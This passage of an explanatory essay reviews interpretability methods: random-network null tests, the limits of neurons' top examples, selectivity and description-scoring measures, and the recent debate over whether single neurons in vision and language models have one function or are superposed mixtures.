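In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted what the photographs showed. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about 500 will give a significant result by chance even if there is no real effect.

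*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, and that researchers should test their findings against randomised networks. The test needs a number T that measures how good a finding is, such as the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier that reads some property from a layer's activations. The researcher computes T for the trained network and for B random ones, and the p-value is

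p = (1 + the number of random networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1).

For pictures of neurons, the test statistic T could be the share of units whose response people predict correctly. If none of 20 random networks has a T as high as the trained one's, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Making networks with random weights takes little compute, so compute is a poor reason to leave out the test.

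The paper applies the test to BERT, an older language model, with 100 random copies. Probes for whether a film review is positive did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. For grammatical categories such as noun and verb, only the middle layers passed the test. Correcting for the number of tests would not remove these findings, because the probes do work, on random networks as well as the trained one.

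The paper exempts exploratory work from needing a null model, so a researcher who uses a feature visualisation only to form hypotheses, as Geirhos and colleagues advise, doesn't need one at that stage. A researcher who publishes the picture as evidence that the network has learned a concept still does.

### Structure that survives random weights

A defender of these methods can reply that language and photographs have structure of their own, which random weights don't destroy. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few concepts from a long list, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the concepts' directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same few concepts are active, so a method that looks for sparse features can still find them. In simulations by Heap and colleagues, small random networks even made some inputs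 look sparser. The success of the film-review probes has a similar explanation. A random embedding still gives "awful" its own vector, and a probe can learn that reviews containing that vector tend to be negative.

The reply is right about what these units and features respond to. The face neurons in an untrained AlexNet do prefer faces, and a picture that shows this is accurate. But finding them in an untrained network undermines the usual conclusion that a network with such neurons has learned to recognise faces. To support that conclusion, the trained network has to do better than a random one, and the difference can be small. In one test from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, probes predicted the location of places from their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% after the embeddings passed through random layers,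 and trained layers did only slightly better than random ones.

A theme that training didn't create can still matter to a trained network. Baek and colleagues found that they could detect faces using only the responses of face neurons in untrained networks. Training could leave such a neuron almost unchanged while adjusting later layers to use its output. The neuron's picture would look the same before and after training, so a comparison with the untrained network would wrongly suggest that the neuron is unimportant.

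## What a neuron's top examples leave out

A neuron's top examples can share a real theme that training produced, even when most of the neuron's responses are to something else. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 images in a dataset show dogs. A neuron's activation exceeds some threshold on 400 images, of which 80 show dogs and 320 do not. The nine images that activate it most all show dogs.

| | Neuron fires | Neuron doesn't fire | Total |
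|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No dog | 320 | 9,580 | 9,900 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

Suppose a neuron fires on 80 of the 100 dog images in a dataset and on 400 images in total. It fires on 80% of the dog images, but dogs appear in only 20% of the images that make it fire. Someone who sees its top nine examples, all of them dogs, will probably assume that both percentages are close to 100%.

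The display correctly shows that the neuron's strongest responses are to dogs. If dogs were scattered at random among the 400 firings, the chance of nine dogs at the top would be about one in three million. An image with a dog is also about 25 times as likely to make the neuron fire as an image without one. But images without dogs are 99 times as common, so they still cause most of the firings.

Top examples can't show whether a neuron's weaker firings matter. For some neurons they may not, because later layers may react only to very high activations. An easy improvement is to display nine firings chosen at random, of which about two would show dogs. Random firings wouldn't help much with a neuron that responds when something is missing, the subject of *What is Missing?* (2026). Images that lack dogs, for example, may have no visible theme.

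### The butterfly unit

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) reported that networks trained only to classify scenes learn to detect objects. They had raters look at the 60 images that activated a unit most, and called the unit an object detector if more than 75% of those images showed the same thing. This rule measures how often the object appears in the images that activate the unit most, but not in the other images that activate it.

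Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared this rule with other measures of selectivity, the extent to which a unit responds to one kind of input and not to others. They recorded the responses of 5,210 units in AlexNet's last three hidden layers to 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. They used ImageNet's labels instead of raters.

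Unit 1199 in the sixth layer responds inconsistently to monarch butterflies, although its top 60 photographs make it look like an excellent detector, since 59 of them show one. The dataset's 1,241 monarchs produce activations across the unit's whole range. The average is 39, compared with a maximum of 95, and 72 monarchs give exactly zero. Gale and colleagues also object that the top 60 include only 5% of the monarchs. That objection is weak, because a perfect detector's top 60 would also include only 5%.

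A fairer test is to measure what share of monarch photographs activate a unit more than every photograph of anything else. The highest share for any unit and class was 8%. One odd photograph can ruin the score, but the results were similar when 5% of the photographs were allowed to be wrong.

Two other measures use the whole dataset instead of the top few images. The first compares the average activation for a class, μ_A, with the average for everything else, μ_B:

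(μ_A − μ_B) / (μ_A + μ_B)

Unit 1199 scores 0.92 out of 1, but a unit that responds to a single photograph of a class and to nothing else scores 1. One unit in the seventh layer scored 0.94 for a class that made up only 11 of its top 100 photographs. Another scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, although the most common class among its top photographs was orangutans.

The second measure, informedness, is the share of the class above a threshold plus the share of everything else below it, minus 1, at the threshold that gives the highest result. Unit 1199 scores 0.82, which could mean that 90% of monarchs and 8% of other photographs are above the threshold. That would be about 1,100 monarchs and 57,600 other photographs, so 98% of the photographs above the threshold wouldn't be monarchs. Gale and colleagues put the share above 99%, slightly higher than their other figures for the unit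 allow. The dog neuron also scores well, at 0.77, although four fifths of its firings aren't on dogs. When a concept is rare, a unit can have high informedness for it and still fire mostly on other things.

The measures agree poorly across units. The share of a unit's top images that belong to one class had a correlation of only 0.38 with the measure based on averages, and 0.15 with informedness. People described one fifth-layer unit's feature visualisations as dogs, and the photograph that activates it most shows a retriever, but the class with the highest average activation is computer monitors.

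A unit's top images can also hide its preference for a category. Gale and colleagues examined units in newer networks that Bau and colleagues' pixel-labelling method had identified as bus detectors. One of these units, in GoogLeNet, responded on average about three times as strongly to buses as to other photographs, but none of its top 100 photographs was labelled as a bus. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so some of the 100 may contain a bus in the background.

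Gale and colleagues found evidence that the units they tested don't detect ImageNet's classes reliably. They conclude that these networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers, which is a broader claim than their evidence supports. A good detector of orange-and-black wings, for example, would do badly in a test for monarchs. Gale and colleagues accept that unit 1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than elsewhere, and that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is partly a matter of definition.

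*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) reached a similar result for a different kind of network, TabPFN, which works on tables of data. Knauer and Rodner used hospital records labelled with diagnostic codes to look for neurons that respond to a single concept. They scored each neuron's link to each code by how unusual its strength was compared with the network's other neurons. A neuron's selectivity for a code is that code's share of the neuron's total score across all codes. Most neurons weren't selective, the highest selectivity was 0.73 out of 1, and the best candidates passed a significance test in only two of four tasks. The measure also tends to give higher values when fewer concepts are tested.

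### One neuron, three meanings

The dog neuron's figures depend on the dataset as well as on the neuron. If dogs make up a share d of the images, and 80% of dogs and 3.2% of other images fire the neuron, the share of firings that show dogs is

0.8d / (0.8d + 0.032(1 − d)).

Dogs make up 20% of the images that activate the neuron when 1% of the dataset is dogs, and 96% when half of it is. Without any dogs in the dataset, the top nine examples would come from the 320 other images that activate the neuron. If the ones that activated it most strongly showed sheep, the same neuron would look like a sheep detector.

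In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at which sentences from several collections of text most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of the language model BERT. The top questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described a historical event. In the top sentences from a sample of online novels, characters took things out of pockets and briefcases. Each collection alone would have suggested a clear but different meaning for the neuron.

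To measure how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues drew sets of ten sentences from four collections, which had 624,712 sentences in total. Each set contained the top examples of a neuron, the top examples of a random direction, or sentences chosen at random. Two people judged whether each set had a pattern, such as a shared topic or sentence structure, and marked the sentences that fitted it. They knew which collection the sentences came from but not whether the set was random.

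| Source of the ten sentences | Number | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The top examples clearly have more in common than random sentences do. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections, and random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. One likely reason is that the "neurons" here are the coordinates of BERT's final summary of a sentence. They don't have the ReLU cut-off that may make single neurons special in image networks, so the finding that random directions do as well as neurons may not hold for neurons of the usual kind.

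Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a concept can be present in the space of activations:

- A global concept has a direction along which it becomes more common everywhere. If mathematics is a global concept, moving along its direction from any sentence leads to more sentences about mathematics.
- A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but the direction works only in the region that one collection occupies.
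- A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction of its own. Sentences about mathematics are close together, but no direction leads to more and more of them.

They found evidence for both kinds of direction. For each neuron, they sorted a collection's sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether each word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single collection, 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with about 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a trend in all four collections, but that is still far more than chance would produce in all four. Some directions therefore do seem to have a general meaning, but most of the trends depend on the collection.

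Local concepts help explain why there are patterns at all. The four collections occupy separate regions of the space, and within each region similar sentences are close together. The sentence furthest along a direction often has similar neighbours, which then also rank among the top ten. The viewer sees a theme and attributes it to the direction, although it comes from the cluster. In support of this, the top sentences resembled their nearest neighbours more closely when people had found a pattern. The evidence doesn't show how much of the effect comes from clusters. The six annotators found from about 0.6 to 1.6 patterns per set, so people's readiness to see patterns also contributed.

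A few unusual sentences are also top examples for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric is among the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. The most unusual 1% of Quora questions account for 48% of all top places, so two neurons can seem to share a theme because the same outliers strongly activate both. The changes of meaning persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed these questions.

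The results show that a clear theme in one collection is a poor basis for predicting how neuron 221 responds to other text, but they don't rule out a consistent role for the neuron. It may respond to several things, or to one thing that is hard to name, and researchers still dispute how to tell these cases apart.

More recent methods have a similar problem. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested language models' descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. They measured how consistently a feature kept its score when they changed the text, on a scale where 1 means the score depends only on the feature. Across two models and four kinds of score, consistency ranged from 0.02 to 0.41 when they switched between four text collections, and from about 0 to 0.35 when they drew new random examples from the same collection. Average scores stayed fairly steady,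 so a researcher who reported only the average wouldn't notice that the best-scoring features kept changing.

Some features may really be specific to code or to encyclopedia articles, as van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge. But that doesn't explain the disagreement between random draws, or between two general collections of web text. That disagreement may arise because their samples of 10,000 short passages contain too few examples of rare features.

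### Scores that miss a wrong description

A score for a description should fall when the description gets worse. Oikarinen and colleagues test for this with two checks. Each starts with a good description and a list of the inputs it applies to. The missing-labels check removes the label from a random half of those inputs, which makes the description too specific. The extra-labels check adds the label to an equal number of other inputs, chosen at random, which makes it too general. The dog neuron shows what happens to four possible scores.

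| Images with the label | Share of top nine | Share of all firings | Share of labelled images that fire | Overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 dogs | 100% | 20% | 80% | 19% |
| A random half of the dogs | About 50% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| The dogs and 100 random others | 100% | 21% | 42% | 16% |

The share of the top nine images that fit a description doesn't fall when the description becomes too general, as with "pet" and "animal" in the earlier example. The same is true of the share of all the images the neuron fires on, since adding labels can't lower it. The share of labelled images that make the neuron fire has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't fall when half the dogs lose their labels. IoU, which here compares sets of images instead of areas, falls in both cases.

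Oikarinen and colleagues treat the description as a predictor of the neuron, so they call the share of firings that show the concept "recall" and the share of concept inputs that cause firing "precision". Many readers will expect the reverse. Gale and colleagues treat the neuron as a detector of a class, so they use "precision" for the share of the top images that belong to the class.

The two checks were applied to 18 scores, using simulated neurons and real ones from vision and language models. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in every version of both checks.

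| Result | Scores |
|---|---|
| Pass both checks | Correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 (an average of the two shares), area under the precision-recall curve |
| Don't reliably detect descriptions that are too general | Share of firings with the concept, balanced accuracy, AUC, correlation on a mixture of top and random inputs |
| Don't reliably detect descriptions that are too specific | Share of concept inputs that fire, difference in average activation, inverse AUC, inverse balanced accuracy |
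| Fail both | Plain accuracy, rank correlation |

Most failures occur when the neuron fires rarely. Suppose a neuron fires on exactly the 0.1% of inputs that contain its concept. Balanced accuracy averages the share of firings and the share of non-firings that the description gets right. If the description wrongly includes another 0.1% of inputs, half of what it covers is wrong, but balanced accuracy drops only from 100% to 99.95%. AUC, the chance that the description ranks a random firing above a random non-firing, has the same weakness. Oikarinen and colleagues classify the two-choice photograph task as roughly a measure of AUC, so people can do well on it even if their idea of what a unit detects is much too broad.

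Passing these checks is only a minimum requirement, and a score that fails one can still be useful. A second test used neurons with known roles, such as output neurons, to measure how well each score ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones, with 1 being perfect. Correlation did best, at 0.88. The share of concept inputs that make the neuron fire fails the missing-labels check but still reached 0.80, close to IoU's 0.81. The share of firings where the concept is present reached only 0.67.

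When half the inputs came from the neuron's top examples and half were random, correlation dropped from 0.88 to 0.66. The formula was the same in both cases, so the drop is good evidence that oversampling the top examples is itself harmful.

The way researchers build such samples can reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* examined public data for GPT-2 in which a language model judges whether the marked words in a text fit a feature's description. The texts that don't activate the feature usually have more marks. A rule that was given the number of marks in those texts, but not the description, was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the language models. High scores are therefore weak evidence that the descriptions are accurate, although the paper found no proof that published rankings of features are wrong.

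### Testing a description on new inputs

Several methods from 2026 treat the theme of the top examples as a hypothesis and test it on new inputs. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* first discards neurons whose high activations don't stand out enough from their typical ones. For each remaining neuron, it groups crops of the top 20 images by similarity and picks descriptions for each group from a list of concepts. An image generator then makes new pictures from each description, and the method records how many activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary images do. For one neuron, the top examples suggested "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The new pictures passed the threshold 26% of the time for the first description and 98% for the second, so the method rejected the first.

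On a ResNet-50, the average success rate was 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. Part of that gain comes from the verification step, which drops descriptions that score below average, so that only the rest count towards the reported average. Without that step, the rate was 73%, which is a fairer figure to compare with 58% and still a clear improvement.

The success rate is the share of concept inputs that activate the neuron, so it doesn't penalise descriptions that are too specific. If generated images of dogs activate the dog neuron as often as real ones do, the description "dog" would succeed 80% of the time, and the test would not reveal the 320 other images. "Poodle" might do equally well. The method can identify descriptions whose inputs don't activate the neuron, which is an improvement on trusting the top examples, but it can't establish that a description covers most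 of what the neuron responds to.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) has a language model revise its label for a neuron over ten rounds. In each round, the model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the concept's score is the neuron's average activation on those pictures. The model receives the earlier scores before proposing another concept. For one neuron, this changed the label from "pool table" to "weightlifting".

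Across six combinations of network and training data, a picture of the concept LINE chose for a neuron activated that neuron more than a control image did 93 to 97% of the time. But the average correlation between a neuron's activations and how well images matched its label was below 0.1 in every case. A second model judged how well the images matched, so its errors may have lowered the correlation, and the earlier methods also stayed below 0.1. Still, we would expect this contrast if the labels describe what activates a neuron strongly but not most of its ordinary responses. LINE searches for concepts that produce high activation, so it is biased towards extremes in the same way as top examples.

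The same approach also works on biological neurons. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) generated images from descriptions of neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys, and the neurons' responses to these images were extreme compared with their responses to natural images. For a neuron that responded to eye-like shapes, however, the images did not fully capture how little the background's colour affected its response.

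With language models, some descriptions fail even this one-sided test. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) tested several coffee-related features using ten words or phrases chosen to match each feature's description, such as "WiFi" for a feature about cafes. No feature responded significantly more to its own words than to the others. Either a bad description or an unreliable feature can cause such a failure. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) separated these causes by testing features without using their descriptions. A language model wrote new texts that resembled a feature's top examples, and the researchers counted how many activated the feature.

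A test can also look for errors in a proposed description in both directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) has a language model write texts that contain no reasoning but might still activate a supposed reasoning feature, and reword passages of real reasoning so that they might no longer activate it. For the dog neuron, the first method would look for images without dogs that still activate it, and the original dataset already contains 320 of them.

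## Whether neurons that look like mixtures really are

If a neuron's top examples seem to have nothing in common, the neuron may do several jobs, or the viewer may have missed the one thing the examples share. For six years, the best-known neuron thought to do several jobs was one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it does only one. Cammarata had helped make the neuron famous, and now thinks that mistakes like this one led much of the field to misjudge neural networks.

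### How two neurons could store five concepts

Polysemantic neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The most popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. Each neuron then helps represent several concepts, so the examples that activate it most strongly are a mixture.

A blog post for general readers, Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, explains how two neurons could represent five concepts. One way is to space the concepts evenly around a circle and use each point's two coordinates as the activations, which can be negative here:

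| Concept | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Apple | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Heart | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Flower | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Eye | 0.31 | −0.95 |

The top examples for neuron B would show apples and hearts, which have nothing in common. A later layer can still separate the concepts. To detect apples, it multiplies the two activations by 0.31 and 0.95 and adds the results. The total is 1 for an apple, 0.31 for a dog or a heart, and negative for the other two. A bias of −0.31 and a ReLU then make the output zero for everything except the apple.

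The scheme fails when a dog and a heart appear in the same image. Their activations add up to 0.19 for A and 0.59 for B, and the check for apples gives 0.62. After applying the bias, the network detects an apple that isn't there and misses both the dog and the heart. Such errors matter less if the concepts are rare, because rare concepts seldom occur together. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a small network to store 400 features in 30 neurons, and it stored more of them when they were rarer.

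If superposition is common, better pictures of single neurons won't help much, because no single theme unites the apples and hearts that a neuron responds to. Researchers would need to find the direction that represents each concept, which is what sparse autoencoders are for. But if each neuron detects one concept and the pictures obscure it, there are no mixtures for an autoencoder to separate.

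### Why many researchers gave up on single neurons

Olah and colleagues reported two signs of superposition in InceptionV1. One was the neuron for cats and cars. The other was a circuit, or group of connected neurons, in which a car detector seemed to spread its output over several later neurons that mostly respond to dogs. They thought the network was storing information about cars in the dog neurons for a later layer to recover. They found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the network's last layer.

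Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues scored the neurons of a one-layer model for clarity on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used one language model to describe the neurons of another, and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. The BERT neuron whose apparent meaning depended on which collection of text researchers used was further evidence against interpreting neurons individually. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders instead.

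A neuron can get a low clarity score because it is a mixture or because the tool failed to find what the neuron does. The evidence from 2020 to 2023 didn't clearly separate these possibilities, and tools have improved since then.

### A second look at InceptionV1

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis. It reinterprets both signs of superposition in InceptionV1.

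Under the new explanation, the cat and car neuron detects a V shape, which cat faces and car fronts share. According to an article in the Chinese technology press, 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), fox faces, flames and jets of water from a fireboat also excite the neuron, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. Cammarata's team kept the search for feature visualisations closer to the activations that photographs produce, and looked at what most suppresses the neuron as well as what most excites it. The round shapes help identify what the neuron computes, but ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so later layers receive the same value whether the total is slightly or strongly negative.

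The flames and water jets are good evidence, because someone who thought the neuron responded to a mixture of cats and cars wouldn't have predicted them. However, "V shape" is broad enough to also fit open books, beaks and neckties, and its fit to cat legs is less obvious. A label that is too general easily passes a test on inputs that excite the neuron. Drawings of plain Vs and circles, with no cats or cars in them, would test the label better.

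Cammarata argues that the network can't be storing cars in the circuit's combination of dog neurons, because no later neuron reads them back out. According to 雷峰网, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and is symmetrical, and both the car and dog classes use that information. Dogs dominate the feature visualisations because the training photographs contain so many of them. Cammarata knows of no second published circuit of this kind. Others may exist, especially since many researchers had stopped looking at neurons, but a single published example is a weak basis for a general theory of neural networks.

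Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with improvements from newer image networks, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, 99 to 100% of neurons were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable, though smaller networks had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars.

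The retrained network shows that changing a network's design can make its neurons much easier to read, but not that the original neurons were readable. Cammarata accepts that the original design still produces messy deep layers when retrained, so people who found those layers confusing were partly right. The dispute is about the cause. Cammarata blames an ordinary failure of learning, in which neurons also come to respond to neighbouring concepts, rather than a deliberate packing of unrelated concepts into one neuron.

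Cammarata calls this kind of growth recursive generalisation. In one example from a language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". 雷峰网 describes a neuron that first responded to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. Each step is reasonable, but someone who is shown only the rapeseed and the broccoli still sees a mixture.

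A long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two concepts, so finding such a chain after training is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if the neuron acquired its responses in that order during training, as Cammarata reports for "iy". A useful baseline would be how often people could construct an equally convincing history for randomly chosen responses.

雷峰网 also reports an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results. Cammarata cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If having too few neurons causes superposition, the 10 units should have responded to mixtures of unrelated features. Instead, all 10 were interpretable and responded to broader concepts. One responded to curves and loops, in place of ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two responded to circles.

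This is the most useful of the vision experiments, but curves are a lenient test because they are common in photographs, and superposition works best for rare concepts, which seldom interfere with each other. A similar squeeze on a layer that distinguishes dog breeds would be more informative.

### Nine poles in ten

The estimate that attracted the most attention concerns Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Like other language models, it keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to that list. Its neurons are in layers known as MLPs. A neuron of this type calculates two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, and its activation is

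a = SiLU(g) × u

where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ), which behaves much like a smooth ReLU. Since u can be positive or negative, so can the activation. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed list of numbers, so a negative activation subtracts w instead of adding it.

Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with smaller related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and Cammarata's team didn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

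Counting poles gives a more favourable result than counting neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and even those may have two unrelated jobs, one for each sign. The two jobs are always distinguishable within the network, because one adds w and the other subtracts it. That is a good reason to study the poles separately, but readers may well take "90%" to refer to whole neurons.

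The figure also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron activates strongly for the Titanic and more weakly for topics including other voyages, steam engines and technologies of that era. In the small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted. The dog neuron in the previous section would also pass such a test, although most of its activations have nothing to do with dogs.

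Weak tools can also make a neuron look like a mixture when it isn't. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs until someone noticed that it often fires when the next word is "boat". The tool had analyzed only the preceding text. Cammarata says that closer inspection of seemingly unrelated jobs almost always leads to a similar explanation.

An auditor who can look at the text before and after a token, as well as the neuron's history, has many chances to find a theme. People in the BERT study found patterns in random directions as often as in neurons, so 90% isn't impressive without the same comparison. Cammarata treats the figure as a rough indication. One draft of the essay omitted it, and early readers felt they lacked a reference point.

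### Removing the weak activations

If a neuron's weak activations hardly affect the network, we can reasonably ignore them when deciding how many functions the neuron has. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a companion study to the essay. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses a router to pick a few experts for each token.

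For each token, they removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that increase would lower the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5% to 12.8%. The result means that the network relies mostly on a small set of neurons for each token. That set changes from token to token, so the result doesn't mean that the network could do without 92.2% of its neurons.

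A random rotation of the activations is a natural null model for this result. Each layer has 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, and after a rotation each new number would be a mixture of all of them. These numbers would follow a bell curve, so the strongest 7.8% would account for only about 38% of the total squared activation. Removing the rest would probably raise the loss by much more than 2.9%, so the neurons' own axes do seem special in this respect. Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's activity can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders.

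Sparse activity doesn't show that each active neuron has only one function. In the scheme with two neurons and five concepts, a neuron that rarely fires could still fire for two unrelated concepts. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier parts of the model drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, then grouped the neuron's firings by these connections into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, such as one that responds to Colorado but also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

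The analysis includes random directions as a baseline. Finding few modes in neurons supports analyzing single neurons only if random directions have more modes, or less coherent ones.

Three further tests measure how well a written description of a neuron predicts its behaviour:

- Detection. A language model used the description to decide whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
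- Simulation. The researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with a model's guesses from the description. When the neuron was highly active, the guesses repaired 73% of the damage that such a method could repair.
- Writing. From the description, a model wrote text that excited the neuron more than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation test is the most convincing, because it can penalise predicted activations that are too low as well as too high, and it measures errors by their effect on the model. The detection test is easier to pass than it looks. Suppose a neuron fires in 1% of passages, and a description correctly classifies 95% of those and 95% of the others. In ordinary text, only 16% of the passages it picks out would make the neuron fire. Testing on random text also makes it hard to catch a description that is too broad, since "animal" and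 "pet" both distinguish passages about dogs from passages about tax law. The writing test, like the tests with generated images, shows only that the description names something that strongly activates the neuron.

The strongest activations therefore matter most to the model and are the easiest to describe. Tigges and colleagues find that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This is encouraging for understanding what a model mostly does, but less so for finding rare behaviours, because an average over ordinary text could hide a large error on a few passages.

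### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, start from what a neuron contributes to a model's output, whereas the studies so far start from what makes it fire. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which had also produced some of the strongest evidence against using single neurons to interpret models.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, fires in text about the evangelist John and in text about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. These topics have almost nothing in common, so the neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. But in both cases it makes the model more likely to output the word "John". An automated description of what makes the neuron fire doesn't mention John.

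The researchers used a method called the J-lens to read what neurons add. It estimates which words a list of numbers inside the model will make more likely, by averaging over many texts how small changes at that point in the model affect later calculations. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron always adds a multiple of the same list w. This matters for superposition because if a neuron stored cats and cars together, w would normally push the model towards both, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted one. Such pairs seem to be rare, at least among the concepts the J-lens can show.

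Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the text add enough noise to corrupt the J-lens's average, and built a version that mostly discards them. Because the J-lens shows the most prominent words, it could also miss a weaker second concept.

The "John" neuron shows how much the 1% depends on the choice of concept. The tool and the evangelist share a name, but someone who wanted to know what the model was representing would hardly call them the same thing. The neuron has one output but two meanings, so it is a mixture only if the researcher wants to know its meaning rather than its output.

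Shone and Dunlap address two other reasons for abandoning neurons. A neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers can compare neurons in different parts of a model. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so knowledge may be spread across many neurons that can still be interpreted individually.

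### Larger models use more neurons

The 92.2% figure comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it reports the smallest number of the strongest neurons that can be kept on each token without raising the loss by more than 2.9%.

In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many per token.

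| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Which trend matters depends on the purpose. The falling share means that the model's activity is sparser, but the rising number means that a person trying to follow how the model handles one token has more to examine. If nine in ten of the 286,000 neurons had one clear job, about 28,600 would not, and that person would also have to work out how all the neurons interact. The study doesn't test how many jobs each neuron has, so it doesn't contradict the 90% estimate.

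The study also qualifies the result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where Tigges and colleagues had left one always-active expert untouched. Including that expert raises the share of active neurons kept under their rule from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

Routing tokens to experts can also make neurons look more selective than they are. Suppose the router sends only place names to one expert. A neuron in that expert could respond to almost anything and still have only place names among its top examples. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The effect may be smaller there because the choice of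 expert depends much less on the token.

### Which texts the researchers use

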